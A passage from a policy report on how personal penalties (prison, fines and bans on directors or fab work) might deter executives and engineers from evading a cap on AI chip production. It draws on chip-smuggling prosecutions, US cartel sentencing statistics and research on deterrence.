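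| Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond and two others | Ho ran a supposed property company; Raymond founded a hardware distributor | Conspiracy to export illegally | Lies about the chips' destination | Charged November 2025 |
| Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English | Business partners; Kelly was a marketing executive | Conspiracy to smuggle and violate export controls | Fake buyers in Thailand | Charged March 2026 |
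| Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang | Operators of a small Californian exporter | Violating export controls | Shipments through Singapore and Malaysia | Charged August 2025 |
| Greg Lui | Owner of a Californian computer company | Conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, money-laundering conspiracy | False buyers in Malaysia and Singapore | Arrested October 2026 |

Most of these people owned or ran small trading companies, and none is accused of making chips in secret. Liaw is the closest to a chipmaker's executive, but prosecutors say he hid the scheme from compliance staff at his company, Super Micro, which they have not charged.

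Penalties on large companies in the chip industry have been common. In February 2026, Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, received a $252 million civil penalty for illegally shipping equipment worth half that amount to China. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, admitted in a plea agreement that its employees had transferred restricted technology to a Chinese university. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) mentions no charges against individuals at either company. A production planner at a large chipmaker might therefore think the smuggling cases have little bearing on their own situation.

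### Proving what each person knew

Private messages can directly show what a defendant knew. In March 2024 Kelly allegedly drafted a pitch for partners to help move Nvidia chips to China. Within half an hour, Zheng allegedly replied "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA" and explained that doing so would attract the US government's attention. When Kelly said that other people had already seen the details, Zheng wrote that "no one can hold it as evidence against us". Prosecutors have since presented screenshots of the exchange to a court.

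Payment records can serve the same purpose when people are more discreet. According to Strohm and Shepard's *Two Chinese nationals held in US for smuggling Nvidia AI chips*, Geng and Yang's company sent at least 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but the payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China instead. Investigators could similarly compare customers' payments to a chipmaker with the number of chips it declared.

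In the Super Micro case, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers between boxes and replica servers. Someone who does this can hardly claim to have thought the shipment was lawful. At a fab, a false label or a deleted record would likewise be much stronger evidence of what an engineer knew than the wafers themselves.

Cooperating colleagues can supply information missing from the documents, but they are often trying to protect themselves. The Braunschweig trial was largely about who knew about the software and when. Engineers testified that they had warned of the consequences, while their superiors said nobody had ever discussed anything illegal, according to DWN. The presiding judge said that several witnesses had deliberately given false or imprecise evidence and that one had lied shamelessly. Prosecutors had dropped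 some other cases in return for payments, raising suspicion that witnesses had shaped their testimony to escape trial. By November 2026, the Braunschweig hearings had led to more than 30 investigations for false testimony.

### False declaration or overproduction

A law could make it a crime to exceed the production cap, to declare a false figure, or both. To prove overproduction, prosecutors would have to establish the company's total output for the year, show that it exceeded the cap, and connect the excess to the defendant. The company could dispute how many chips worked and which counted as AI chips. A planner could blame other departments for the excess.

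A false declaration is usually easier to prove than production above the cap, because prosecutors would not need to establish how many chips the company made in total. If they could show that the company had left one batch of 10,000 AI chips out of its declaration, the declaration would be false even if the company had stayed within its cap. The signature on the declaration would also identify at least one person responsible for the figure.

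Schmidt's case illustrates the advantage. He knew the truth when he met the regulators, so prosecutors did not need to connect him with the design of the software or with any of the cars sold before 2015. The comparison has limits, because he pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to violating the Clean Air Act rather than to a separate offence of false declaration, and no jury tested the evidence.

The six defendants whose trial began in November 2026 face a charge closer to overproduction. Prosecutors say the defendants knew about the software and failed in their duty to stop the company from making and selling the cars. They deny the charges or have yet to answer them, and the trial may last two years. That length is partly due to German procedure and the number of defendants, so it is weak evidence about which charge is simpler.

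If the law punishes only deliberate wrongdoing, prosecutors must still prove knowledge for both charges. A signatory could claim to have trusted a figure from the planning department. Legislators could make this defence harder by requiring the signatory to attach the records of wafer starts, memory purchases and test results behind the figure. If those records contradicted the declaration, the signatory could no longer claim not to have received them. If the records were false, investigators could trace them to whoever had prepared them.

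A declaration offence might also miss the people who matter most. Liang's colleagues made the false certifications, and prosecutors charged him with conspiracy. Prosecutors would need a similar charge against a head of operations who ordered the extra wafers orally and signed nothing.

### Cases that never came to light

Investigators caught all these defendants, so their cases cannot show how often concealment succeeds. Volkswagen sold cars with the software for several years before outsiders tested some of them on the road, which anyone who obtained a car could do. But a buyer could not tell from examining an AI chip whether its maker had declared it, unless the monitoring body kept a register of serial numbers that buyers could check.

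The value of the smuggling cases gives only a very rough idea of how much smuggling prosecutors miss. The cases against Hsu, Lui and the Super Micro defendants involve about $3 billion of hardware, if every allegation is true and all the Super Micro servers reached China. Scher and colleagues estimate the value of smuggled H100s at $3 billion to $31 billion, so prosecutors might have found nearly all of the trade or only a tenth of it. This range is unreliable because the cases include newer chips and complete servers, and some of the shipments may have come after those in the estimate.

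These cases also probably make a defendant's knowledge look easier to prove than it is. Conspirators who write incriminating messages are more likely to end up in court than those who speak in person, so the messages that prosecutors quote may be unusually frank. As with the price-fixing cases, there is no record of anyone these prosecutions deterred.

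## Statistics, surveys and experiments on whether personal penalties deter

Researchers have only indirect ways to study the people whom the threat of punishment stops. Some track the number of prosecutions over time or compare companies that formed cartels with companies that apparently did not. Others ask managers what they would do in a hypothetical situation. Most of this research is about cartels or corporate crime in general, and much of it does not separate the effect of punishing a manager from the effect of punishing the company.

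### How often US courts imprison price-fixers

US courts have imprisoned cartel members since 1921, and the United States has unusually full statistics on them. The table covers fiscal years, which end in September. The figures up to 2024 come from the US Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Workload Statistics FY 2015–2024*, and the numbers of people for 2025 come from the department's *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission*. The average term for 2025 is calculated from other official figures.

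| Fiscal year | People charged | People sentenced | Sent to prison | Average prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 66 | 15 | 12 | 402 days |
| 2016 | 52 | 36 | 22 | 330 days |
| 2017 | 27 | 52 | 30 | 262 days |
| 2018 | 28 | 59 | 21 | 285 days |
| 2019 | 15 | 25 | 22 | 179 days |
| 2020 | 22 | 14 | 7 | 449 days |
| 2021 | 29 | 6 | 0 | None |
| 2022 | 31 | 7 | 2 | 456 days |
| 2023 | 22 | 32 | 21 | 447 days |
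| 2024 | 20 | 14 | 5 | 150 days |
| 2025 | 29 | 24 | 13 | About 750 days |

Over these eleven years, courts sentenced 284 people and sent 155 of them (55%) to prison. The average term was about a year. Dividing one year's prison terms by the same year's charges would be misleading, because many cases take longer than a year. In 2018, for example, courts sentenced 59 people but prosecutors charged only 28.

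Total prison days rose by more than 1,200% in 2025, according to *Acting Deputy Assistant Attorney General Daniel Glad Delivers Keynote* (2026), a speech by the official then in charge of the Antitrust Division's criminal cases. The five people imprisoned in 2024 received 750 days between them, so the thirteen in 2025 must have received at least 9,750 days, an average of 750 each. But a single case may explain much of the increase. A court sentenced one defendant to 11 years for his part in a violent conspiracy on the Mexican border. The budget document doesn't give the year of that sentence, but if it was 2025, the other twelve people averaged about 16 months.

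The average prison sentence has varied widely before, from 9 months in 2006, when most of the Korean DRAM executives agreed to plead guilty, to 31 months in 2007, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chart Showing Incarceration Trends*. The number of people charged has also varied. Prosecutors charged between 28 and 60 a year from 1999 to 2008, according to the department's *Antitrust Division Workload Statistics*, and a later edition records a peak of 82 in 2011.

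These sentences are not especially harsh for white-collar crime. TRAC, a research centre that collects US court data, gives an average sentence of 19 months for all federal white-collar crimes between 1986 and 2024. A few long sentences raise that average, and the median was only 6 months.

Personal fines in antitrust cases are small. Between 2015 and 2024, courts fined 212 people an average of about $122,000. These fines totaled $26 million, less than half a percent of the $5.7 billion courts imposed on companies.

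The engineer at the invented chipmaker had a 0.08 overall risk of conviction and would lose $150,000 by refusing to help. If, as in these averages, 55% of convictions lead to prison and the term is one year, the expected cost of prison is 0.08 × 0.55 × $1 million, or $44,000, with a year in prison valued at $1 million. Actual US practice would therefore deter this engineer much less than the two-year sentence in the original example.

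The recent figures are also a poor guide to a large chipmaker because many of the Division's latest convictions are in local or domestic trades, such as asphalt paving in Michigan, roofing in Florida and school sports equipment. The people who run such businesses have fewer lawyers than a chip company's executives and usually live within reach of a US court.

### Why the number of cases does not measure deterrence

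Prosecutors charged 82 people in 2011 and 15 in 2019. The fall could mean that fear of prison kept managers out of cartels, but it could also have happened even if prison deterred few of them.

Suppose a country has 100 cartels, detects 20 of them, and then introduces prison terms. If half the cartels disband and the detection rate stays at 20%, the authorities will find 10. They will also find 10 if no cartel disbands but members hide better and the detection rate falls to 10%. If half disband and fear of prison prompts enough confessions to raise the detection rate to 40%, the authorities will find 20, the same number as before, and the law will appear to have had no effect.

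Authorities discover only an estimated 10% to 20% of cartels, so a modest change in detection could easily hide a large change in offending. The fall in the Division's charges is also hard to interpret. Between 2015 and 2024, the number of people charged fell from 66 to 20, but a shortage of open investigations was not the cause, since the number of grand jury investigations still open at the end of the year rose from 72 to 167.

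The European Union provides a rough comparison, which suggests that the fall in US cartel cases is weak evidence that prison deters. The European Commission can fine companies for joining cartels but cannot imprison anyone, yet the number of cartels it punishes each year has also declined. One explanation is that the Commission became too generous with leniency. Its average discount on fines rose from about 23% in 1998 to nearly 60% in 2020, and in some cases every member of the cartel received one, so companies had less reason to confess before the others did.

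Repeat offending might be more informative. Werden and his co-authors argued in 2011 that no company convicted in the United States had gone on to form a new cartel since 1999, when prosecutors stopped offering foreign executives plea deals without prison. In the EU, about 2% of convicted companies have later joined another cartel. Supporters of prison would expect a difference in this direction, but it is small and reflects only discovered relapses, and American cartel members also face lawsuits for triple damages. The lawsuit now pending against the memory makers alleges the kind of relapse that Werden and his colleagues thought had ended.

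### Which cartel members go to prison

The same records provide more information about the probability of conviction, which matters to anyone deciding whether to take part. Researchers have studied this using the economist John Connor's data set of international cartels, which includes 683 observations from 146 cartels that US authorities punished between 1990 and 2015, with a prison sentence in about 43% of them. A statistical analysis of these observations estimated what made a prison term more likely, and then what made it longer.

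US citizens were much more likely than foreigners to receive a prison sentence, although their terms tended to be a few months shorter. Employees of US-based companies were less likely to receive a prison sentence than employees of foreign companies. On these estimates, prison was most likely for Americans at foreign companies and least likely for foreigners at American companies. The American staff of a Taiwanese chipmaker's US plant would be in the highest-risk group. Most of the people who could run undeclared production at TSMC in Taiwan would be foreigners at a foreign company, whose risk fell between those two extremes.

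Prison was also more likely when the cartel affected more sales in the United States, when the company's own fine was larger, or when the investigation took longer. It was less likely when more of the cartel's members had been in other cartels. Perhaps companies that have been through several investigations know when to confess and how to protect their staff. Chipmakers might learn this too, since a few large companies would deal with the same inspectors every year.

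The analysis is limited to cartels that the authorities punished. It also measures sentences as courts imposed them, although about a quarter were later wholly or partly replaced with milder penalties such as house arrest.

People who stay abroad serve no sentence. Connor (2016) counted 294 executives whom courts had fined or imprisoned and 66 fugitives, of whom 24 came from Japan and 14 from other Asian countries. That is roughly one fugitive for every four or five people punished. Statistics from US courts therefore overstate the risk for a planner in Hsinchu or Seoul, because they leave out the people who never appeared in court.

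### What managers gain from breaking the law

Other studies look at managers' careers and pay instead of court cases. *Does Price Fixing Benefit Corporate Managers?* found that managers of cartel firms enjoy greater job security and larger bonuses. It also found that they were quicker to cash in share options that had risen in value, as one would expect from people who know that the share price depends on something they are hiding. An earlier working paper by the same researchers, *Smokescreen* (Artiga González, Schmid and Yermack, 2013), studied 218 companies accused of price-fixing and reported that they published evasive financial accounts.

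These findings suggest that the managers took detection seriously, since otherwise they probably would not have hidden the violation. A harsher personal penalty could make some managers obey and others falsify their records more carefully. More careful falsification would make a cap on chip production harder to enforce, because enforcement depends on those records.

The larger bonuses have at least two possible explanations. Boards may be rewarding managers for cartel profits, or managers may be demanding more pay for taking a personal risk, as in the theory that a company can compensate its staff in advance. A column in Competition Policy International (2021), a publisher of commentary on competition law, supports the second explanation. It argues that executives who fear for their careers and liberty may be more reluctant to collude than shareholders would like, and that boards might then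 change how they govern and reward executives to align them with shareholders. If that is right, a high bonus at a cartel firm is partly a sign that the personal penalty works, because the company has to pay managers more to break the law. The pay data don't show which explanation is correct, and the accused companies may differ from others in other ways that affect pay.

Some managers may not ask for compensation because they don't expect to be caught. *CEO Overconfidence and Collusion* (Giebel, Marvão and colleagues, 2026) models chief executives who overestimate how well they can conceal a cartel. In the model, these executives are more likely to join a cartel because they expect less punishment, and more likely to stay because they think its future profits are safer. Data on companies and cartels are consistent with this prediction. Overconfident chief executives are more often involved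 in cartels, and overconfidence predicts later involvement.

At the hypothetical chipmaker, where the true probability of detection was 0.2, deterring the executive took a penalty worth $25 million. If the executive believes that clever record-keeping has cut that probability to 0.05, the penalty needed rises to $100 million. No realistic sentence would make up for that mistake. It would be far easier to show the executive that the records will not fool anyone.

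The statistical result could arise even if overconfident executives joined no more cartels than anyone else. In the theory, they misjudge how well they hide things, so they may also hide them badly. Investigators would then catch them more often, and they would be over-represented among known cartel members.

### What reviews of the research found

Single studies can be misleading, so researchers use systematic reviews to find every study of a question and combine the results. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) reviewed studies of legal measures against corporate crime this way in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*. They searched 41 databases and other sources up to the summer of 2012 and included 265 studies. These ranged from experiments to simple correlations, and some measured actual violations while others measured only what people said they would do.

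The review sorted the studies by type of measure, by whether they observed individuals, companies or geographical areas, and by whether they followed those subjects over time. Only 19 of the 40 possible combinations had enough data to calculate an average effect.

Punishment tended to reduce offending, but few of the effects were statistically significant, so chance could explain most of them. This does not show that punishment fails to deter, because a real effect can easily miss significance if the studies are small and measure different things. Less rigorous studies, which lacked an experimental design or statistical controls, found more deterrence, and so did older studies. A reader who saw only the favourable results would therefore probably be too optimistic.

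A few measures seemed to increase offending. This may be because regulators punish companies they already suspect, so heavy punishment and frequent violations appear together without the punishment causing the violations.

The clearest positive result was for what the review calls regulatory policy, which includes inspections and regulators' resources. It had a consistent deterrent effect on individuals, but its effects on companies and areas varied in direction and were not significant.

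A narrower analysis by largely the same team, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), reached a slightly different conclusion after combining 80 effects from 58 studies. Among measures used on their own, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and even this result did not hold for every type of study. The researchers favour an approach similar to responsive regulation, in which regulators start with persuasion and turn to punishment when persuasion fails.

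These reviews provide less evidence about prison for executives than their titles suggest. Their category of punitive sanctions covers measures against companies as well as managers, so a weak average could hide a strong effect of prison and no effect of fines, or the reverse. Their definition of corporate crime also excludes offences that people commit mainly for themselves, so the reviews apply better to a planner who follows orders than to an executive who wants a bonus. The evidence is also old. *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020) plans an update, but a catalogue of such reviews still lists the update as ongoing.

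The reviewers also looked at whether passing a law reduces violations. They found a modest effect on companies and areas, but only in studies that compared different places at one time, and places that pass strict laws may have had fewer violations to begin with. There was too little data to calculate an average effect on individuals.

Recent European cartel laws would also not settle whether prison terms deter. Several countries have introduced prison terms for cartel members since the 1990s, but the courts have hardly used them. Irish courts, for instance, suspended every prison sentence they imposed. If cartels continued under such a law, that would show only that prison sentences have little effect when nobody serves them.

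### Asking people what they would do

Scenario studies avoid some of these problems. The researcher describes a manager who could profit from breaking the law and randomly varies the details, so that one respondent reads that inspectors visit often and another that they visit rarely. Each then estimates how likely they would be to do what the manager did. Because the versions are assigned at random, a difference in the answers must come from the details. Researchers can also survey people who have never been caught.

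Scenario studies have a weakness, because respondents have nothing to lose. They can claim to be honest without giving up a $2 million bonus, and many would like the researcher to think well of them. Mentioning prison in the scenario also prompts them to consider it, whereas a head of operations with an impatient customer might think only about the delivery date.

In laboratory experiments on price fixing, participants can earn more real money by colluding but lose some of it if the experimenter catches them. Tough penalties deter collusion in these games. But a laboratory can't imprison its volunteers or end their careers, so these results concern fines. Participants can also afford the fines, and in theory prison is unnecessary when offenders can afford them.

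Connor reports survey evidence that Asian employers typically used company funds to pay the fines of managers convicted in cartel cases, while American companies did not. The finding about American companies seems to conflict with the view of Werden and his co-authors that employers would usually find some way to pay, but respondents may have been unwilling to admit to payments that could be unlawful. If the finding about Asian employers is right, personal fines would be a particularly weak threat to the staff of Taiwanese and Korean chipmakers.

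People who work with offenders are much more confident than the researchers that personal penalties deter. Glad told cartel lawyers that "prison changes behavior", both for the person sentenced and for others in the industry. He supported this with a colleague's remark that people go to jail and companies do not, which is true but is not evidence of deterrence. Prosecutors see how badly people want to avoid prison once they face charges, but the same people may not have thought about prison when they broke the law.

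Surveys that ask people how much they fear punishment could also understate its deterrent effect. An engineer who has never considered falsifying a record because it is obviously a serious crime might answer that the length of the sentence makes no difference. But that engineer could have learned that the crime is serious partly from seeing people go to prison for it.

### Certainty and severity

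Under Becker's rule, doubling the probability of punishment deters a risk-neutral person as much as doubling its severity. For example, an 8% chance of two years in prison and a 16% chance of one year both come to 0.16 years on average.

A 16% chance of one year in prison and an 8% chance of two years may not be equal in practice. Much of the harm to a professional comes from going to prison at all. Suppose the first year is equivalent to losing $3 million, including the damage to reputation and career, and each further year to losing $1 million. The 16% chance of one year then has an expected loss of $480,000, and the 8% chance of two years only $320,000. The later years of a long sentence are also further in the future, and people who care mostly about this year's bonus will give little thought to a fifth year in prison.

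Some people may instead be especially afraid of very large losses, and they would find a small chance of a long sentence more frightening than the average outcome suggests. The evidence leans towards the likelihood of punishment mattering more than its severity. In both reviews, the category of measures with the best record includes inspections, but it also includes measures such as deregulation, so the result isn't a clean test. The findings on overconfident chief executives point the same way, since these executives misjudge the chance of getting caught.

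US cartel law relies heavily on severity. The maximum sentence is ten years, but the average since 2015 has been about one year. Raising the maximum to fifteen years would probably change very little. The Division has recently put more effort into detection, using wiretaps and covert recordings. Since July 2025 it has also offered informants 15% to 30% of the money recovered in cases worth at least $1 million. It paid the first reward, $1 million, in January 2026 to someone who reported bid-rigging in online auctions of used cars. Glad says the programme has brought in many credible tips, but it is too new to show whether it deters anyone.

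Severity still matters once an investigation has begun, because a planner who faces a long sentence has more reason to testify against the head of operations. Longer sentences can therefore make it more likely that the planner's superiors are punished.

### Applying the findings to a monitored fab

The chance of detection seems to be the most important difference between a cartel and a chip factory under a production cap. Cartels meet in private, and the authorities usually learn of them when someone confesses. A fab is a large building at a known address, with production records that inspectors could cross-check. If inspectors had access to honest records, detection might be much more likely than the 10% to 20% estimated for cartels.

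A higher chance of detection could change the invented engineer's decision. If 40% of those detected are convicted, and 55% of those convicted get a one-year prison term, the expected cost of taking part is $220,000 multiplied by the detection probability. That is $44,000 at a detection probability of 0.2 and $176,000 at 0.8. Refusing would cost the engineer $150,000, so the engineer would refuse at any detection probability above about 0.68, even if sentences were no longer than those US courts already impose on price-fixers.

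Prison alone would not deter the executive even if inspectors discovered every violation and the executive valued avoiding a year in prison at $5 million. The expected cost of prison would be 0.4 × 0.55 × $5 million, or $1.1 million, well below the $2 million bonus.

The finding that inspections influence individuals probably applies to a fab better than anything else in this research, because it does not depend on a conspiracy between competitors. The evidence on overconfidence also seems relevant, since a chip executive, just like a price-fixer, can overestimate how well false records will fool inspectors. This gives inspectors a reason to be conspicuous, because an executive who has seen them catch a small discrepancy is less likely to believe that they would miss a large one. US sentencing figures apply less well, because they come from an offence with identifiable victims and a century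 of case law, and most of the relevant engineers work outside the US.

A cap would also make deterrence easier to measure than it has been for cartels. Inspectors could choose production batches at random and trace each one to the declaration. If 3 of 1,000 batches were undeclared, the true rate would be about 0.3%, including batches that would otherwise have gone undiscovered. A government could then compare the rate before and after it introduced prison terms. This would work only if inspectors sampled from a complete list of batches, and a cheating company would try to keep undeclared batches off that list. There would also be very few companies to compare, so a change in one company's management could look like the effect of a new law.

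## The record of personal bans

In the invented example, a two-year prison term did not deter the executive, but losing eight years' salary did. The executive would lose that salary only if no chipmaker hired them after prison. Companies have often been willing to rehire cartel managers in their old industry, and a personal ban makes such rehiring unlawful.

### How a ban works

The United Kingdom is among the most active countries in banning people involved in cartels from managing companies. Its regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), asks a court to disqualify a director, and the court must find that the company broke competition law and that the director's conduct makes them unfit to manage a company. The section of the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986 titled *Disqualification for competition infringements* covers directors who contributed to the violation,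 those who had reasonable grounds to suspect it and did nothing, and those who ought to have known. At a chipmaker, the last group might include a director who carelessly signed the production declaration.

An order can bar a person for up to 15 years from being a director of any UK company or taking part, directly or indirectly, in forming, promoting or managing one. Anyone who breaks the order can go to prison for up to two years and may become personally liable for the company's debts. Most directors avoid a hearing by giving the CMA a binding undertaking to stay out of management, usually for less time than the CMA would have sought in court.

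According to the OECD's *Director Disqualification and Bidder Exclusion in Competition Enforcement* (2022), 23 jurisdictions can ban directors for breaking competition law. Five years is a common maximum, though Swedish bans can last ten and a US court has imposed one for life. A criminal conviction in Ireland brings an automatic five-year ban, while Britain and Hong Kong can ban directors without a criminal case. The standard of proof also varies. The OECD prefers the civil standard, which requires a court to find only that a claim is more likely true than not. Under that standard, a government could ban a head of operations for giving an oral order that prosecutors couldn't prove beyond a reasonable doubt.

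### The case for punishing individuals instead of companies

Ginsburg and Wright (2012), in *Antitrust Sanctions*, argue that ever larger corporate fines are the wrong remedy for cartels. Between the early 1990s and the late 2000s, the average fine on a company rose from $480,000 to $44 million in the United States and from about €2 million to €46 million in the EU. Yet they see no sign that cartels became much rarer. In two samples of US price-fixing cases, about 85% of the indicted companies regained their old share price within a year, but those samples end in 2001, before the largest fines.

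They explain that shareholders bear the fine but cannot supervise a sales manager, while the manager bears almost none of it. They would therefore punish people according to their part in the violation. Whoever fixed the prices would face prison, a fine and a ban. Accomplices, and directors or officers who negligently failed to supervise, would face a fine and a ban. A company that had made a reasonable effort to obey the law would pay no fine. If applied to undeclared chips, this last rule could let a company keep a $200 million profit from a rogue manager's extra output, unless the government confiscated it separately.

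Over the same period, the average US prison term for price-fixers rose from 247 to 717 days, so if the persistence of cartels shows that fines fail, it also shows that prison fails. Ginsburg and Wright reply that personal penalties are probably still too low, but a supporter of corporate fines could equally say that fines are still too low.

Bans have practical advantages that don't depend on this evidence. They cost the state little, while a US federal prisoner cost about $27,000 a year in 2010. Prosecutors can also negotiate them. Ginsburg and Wright suggest that the Justice Department offer defendants less prison time in return for a ban on managing any listed company, or any company in a particular industry that operates in or sells into the United States. The industry ban could cover a Taiwanese or Korean chipmaker with American customers.

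Some authorities, such as the European Commission, cannot seek prison terms. In *Reforming the European Commission's Enforcement of Cartel Law*, Whelan (2022) argues that the Commission should be able to fine the people who run cartels as well as their companies. Under his proposal, the Commission would impose the fines through an administrative procedure, and courts would only review them. He thinks an ordinary EU regulation could create this power, whereas letting the Commission imprison people would require changing the EU treaties.

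Whelan argues that a personal fine can be much smaller than a corporate one because an employee's gain from a cartel may be only a bonus or a promotion. He also doubts that companies will discipline their staff, since they may need those employees' cooperation to get leniency. A personal fine would give employees a reason to resist pressure from their superiors and, if individuals could get leniency, to confess before their employer did.

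The hypothetical engineer shows the limits of this argument. With an 8% overall risk of punishment, deterring the engineer required a penalty worth $1.9 million. Even if every discovered violation led to a fine, the fine would have to be $750,000. Portugal, which already fines individuals in this way, caps the fine at 10% of their annual pay from the company, or $25,000 for an engineer with an assumed salary of $250,000.

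The employer might also repay the fine. Whelan would prohibit this, as New Zealand does, and hopes the stigma of an official penalty would deter people whose employers pay anyway. A ban is harder to undo, because the employer can replace a banned manager's income but cannot lawfully give the job back.

### Bans in practice

The British regulator gained the power to seek competition bans in 2003 but didn't use it until December 2016, when a director of an online poster company accepted a five-year ban for price-fixing. In an earlier criminal case over a marine hose cartel, a court imprisoned three men and banned them for five to seven years.

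By late 2022 the CMA had secured bans on 25 directors, only one through a court order. Four more followed in 2023, according to the CMA's *Supply of construction services*. *Bitter medicine for Cinven*, a late 2025 note by the law firm Bristows, still put the total at 29, or about three a year since the first. The total may have risen in 2026, because the CMA was reportedly considering action against two executives of Cinven, the former private equity owner of a drug company that charged the National Health Service excessive prices for thyroid tablets.

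The 13 bans that the OECD describes individually run from 3 to 12 years, with a median of 5. The two longest went to directors of a concrete company who gave undertakings only after the CMA had taken them to court. A director of another company in the same case had settled earlier and accepted a ban of seven and a half years, according to the CMA's *Supply of precast concrete drainage products*. Worse conduct by the two directors might explain part of the difference.

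Most of the people banned ran small British companies and had close knowledge of the violation. Michael Martin, an estate agent, is the closest match to a head of operations who leaves the work to others. He did not attend any cartel meetings, but he let an employee attend one and then allowed his company to carry out the agreement. The court banned him for seven years.

Other countries have been more hesitant. By 2022, Sweden had never used its power to impose personal bans. Switzerland's parliament rejected a proposal for personal penalties. Possible reasons, according to the OECD, include the cost of proving individual responsibility and the risk that people would stop giving evidence against their companies.

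American financial regulation has a longer record. Since at least the early 1980s, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the stock market, has negotiated settlements that bar people accused of securities violations from being officers or directors of listed companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has barred people from whole activities, such as processing payments, collecting debts or selling by telephone. Its orders are a closer model for a ban on fab work because they don't depend on a person's title. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that the government could prosecute bankers for the same conduct that had led a regulator to bar them from banking, so a ban doesn't rule out a prison sentence.

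It is unclear how much these bans change behaviour. The OECD calls their deterrent effect "very hard to measure", and neither it nor Ginsburg and Wright give an estimate. Both rely partly on a British survey in which respondents ranked disqualification second only to criminal penalties. Three bans a year, mostly at small companies, would give researchers little to compare. Many people also seem not to know the law. In 2018 CMA research, 41% of respondents did not know that attending a price-fixing meeting with competitors was illegal. Ignorance would probably be less of a problem under a production cap, which would apply to a few large companies with inspectors on site.

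### Directorships and fab work

A ban on directorships and management could be decisive for the executive, who earns $3 million a year and would give up $5 million to avoid a year in prison. The penalty had to be worth $25 million to outweigh the bonus. Two years in prison ($10 million) and a five-year ban ($15 million) add up to that amount. Without prison, the ban would have to last more than eight years, or more than twelve if the executive could earn $1 million a year as a consultant while banned.

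The same ban would hardly affect a process engineer, who is not a director and does not manage a company. She could return to her old job unless the ban covered work in any fab. Ginsburg and Wright point out that bans weigh more heavily on people whose skills are specific to one industry, and a process engineer's skills are highly specific to chipmaking.

Suppose a banned engineer is 45, earned $250,000 a year in a fab and could earn $130,000 elsewhere (both figures are invented). The $120,000 difference is roughly what her specialised training is worth each year, and she would lose it for as long as the ban lasted. Chip technology changes quickly, so after ten years away she might never return to her old pay, in which case she would lose $120,000 a year until she retired at 65.

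The table leaves out interest and values a year in prison at $1 million, as before. It also includes a colleague on the same pay who is 62 and plans to retire at 65.

| Penalty | Loss at age 45 | Expected loss at 45, with a risk of 0.08 | Loss at age 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban on directorships | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Seven months in prison | $580,000 | $47,000 | $580,000 |
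| Five-year fab ban | $600,000 | $48,000 | $360,000 |
| One year in prison | $1 million | $80,000 | $1 million |
| Ten-year fab ban | $1.2 million | $96,000 | $360,000 |
| One year in prison, then a ten-year fab ban | $2.2 million | $176,000 | $1.2 million |
| Ten-year fab ban, old pay never regained | $2.4 million | $192,000 | $360,000 |

A five-year fab ban would be about as bad for the younger engineer as seven months in prison, the median sentence in the DRAM cases. Neither would deter her, because she would lose $150,000 by refusing to help. A year in prison followed by a ten-year ban would deter her, slightly more strongly than the original example's two years in prison. A ten-year ban alone would be enough if the civil standard of proof raised the chance of punishment after discovery from 0.4 to about 0.63.

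These results depend heavily on the pay gap. If she could earn $220,000 at a company that makes displays or solar cells, a ten-year fab ban would cost her only $300,000. Extending the ban to those industries would increase her loss, but the extension would be hard to justify as a way to protect a cap on AI chips.

A fab ban would also cost society more than Ginsburg and Wright allow. If an expert engineer spends ten years in a job that makes little use of her training, the public loses what she would have produced. Their description of bans as "effectively costless" may be nearly true for a manager who is easy to replace.

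British judges can make exceptions to director bans partly because a person's expertise is scarce. In 2024 a court let a Mr Brown, who had accepted a seven-year ban for price-fixing in the demolition industry, act as a director of his company's parent. Bristows reports that the judge considered his minor role, his remorse and his knowledge of a niche trade that involves explosives and asbestos. A chipmaker could argue that almost any senior process engineer is just as hard to replace.

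### Ways around a ban

A banned person might do the same work under another title. British bans forbid even indirect participation in management, but an engineer who only advised a fab on its manufacturing process would probably not be taking part in management. An FTC order cited by Ginsburg and Wright was stricter, prohibiting the defendants from accepting any payment from anyone in the business concerned. A similar rule for fabs would cover consultancy. It would also stop a chipmaker from compensating banned engineers for their lost pay. Doing so for twenty engineers over ten years would cost $24 million, far less than the $200 million gain from the undeclared chips.

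A personal ban would be easier to enforce at fabs than in most industries. There are few advanced fabs, and inspectors could compare each fab's staff lists and entry records with a register of banned people. It would be much harder to detect a banned person giving advice by telephone.

The most serious gap in personal bans is that they don't cover work abroad. The OECD accepts that this weakens bans on cartel directors, but for AI chips it could make them counterproductive, because an engineer who joined a fab outside the agreement would take her expertise with her. The ban would also make her cheaper to recruit. A foreign fab would have had to offer her more than $250,000 a year before the ban, but afterwards anything above $130,000 would be an improvement. A prison term would at least keep her in the country until her release.

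Under mutual recognition, each member of the agreement would enforce the others' bans. If the United States and South Korea had both joined, an engineer banned in the United States could not move to a South Korean fab. Some governments might resist. Latvia's justice ministry, for instance, rejected a plan to let the competition authority penalise company officials, on the grounds that it did not fit the national legal system. A country that punishes individuals only on the criminal standard of proof might also refuse to enforce a ban that a foreign court had imposed on the civil standard.

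Mutual recognition would not bind countries outside the agreement, but members could pressure employers there by refusing to trade with any fab that hired a banned engineer. This could work against a fab that needed foreign customers or ASML's machines. A state-backed fab that had already lost access to both would have little reason to comply.

Visa refusals would probably make the leak of expertise worse. They would keep a banned engineer out of countries where mutual recognition already bars her from fab work, but leave her free to work in countries outside the agreement. The prospect of losing the right to travel might deter some people. But to keep a banned engineer's expertise from leaving, a government would have to stop her from going abroad, perhaps by withdrawing her passport, and that is hard to defend if no criminal court has convicted her.

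A government could instead let banned engineers work under supervision. The court that made an exception for Brown limited his financial authority and required regular reports to a government agency. An engineer could similarly work on phone processors, with no access to AI production lines or their records. She would have much less reason to go abroad. But she would also keep most of her pay, so the threat of a ban would do little to deter her from working on undeclared chips.

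## Whether courts outside the United States would convict their own chip executives and engineers

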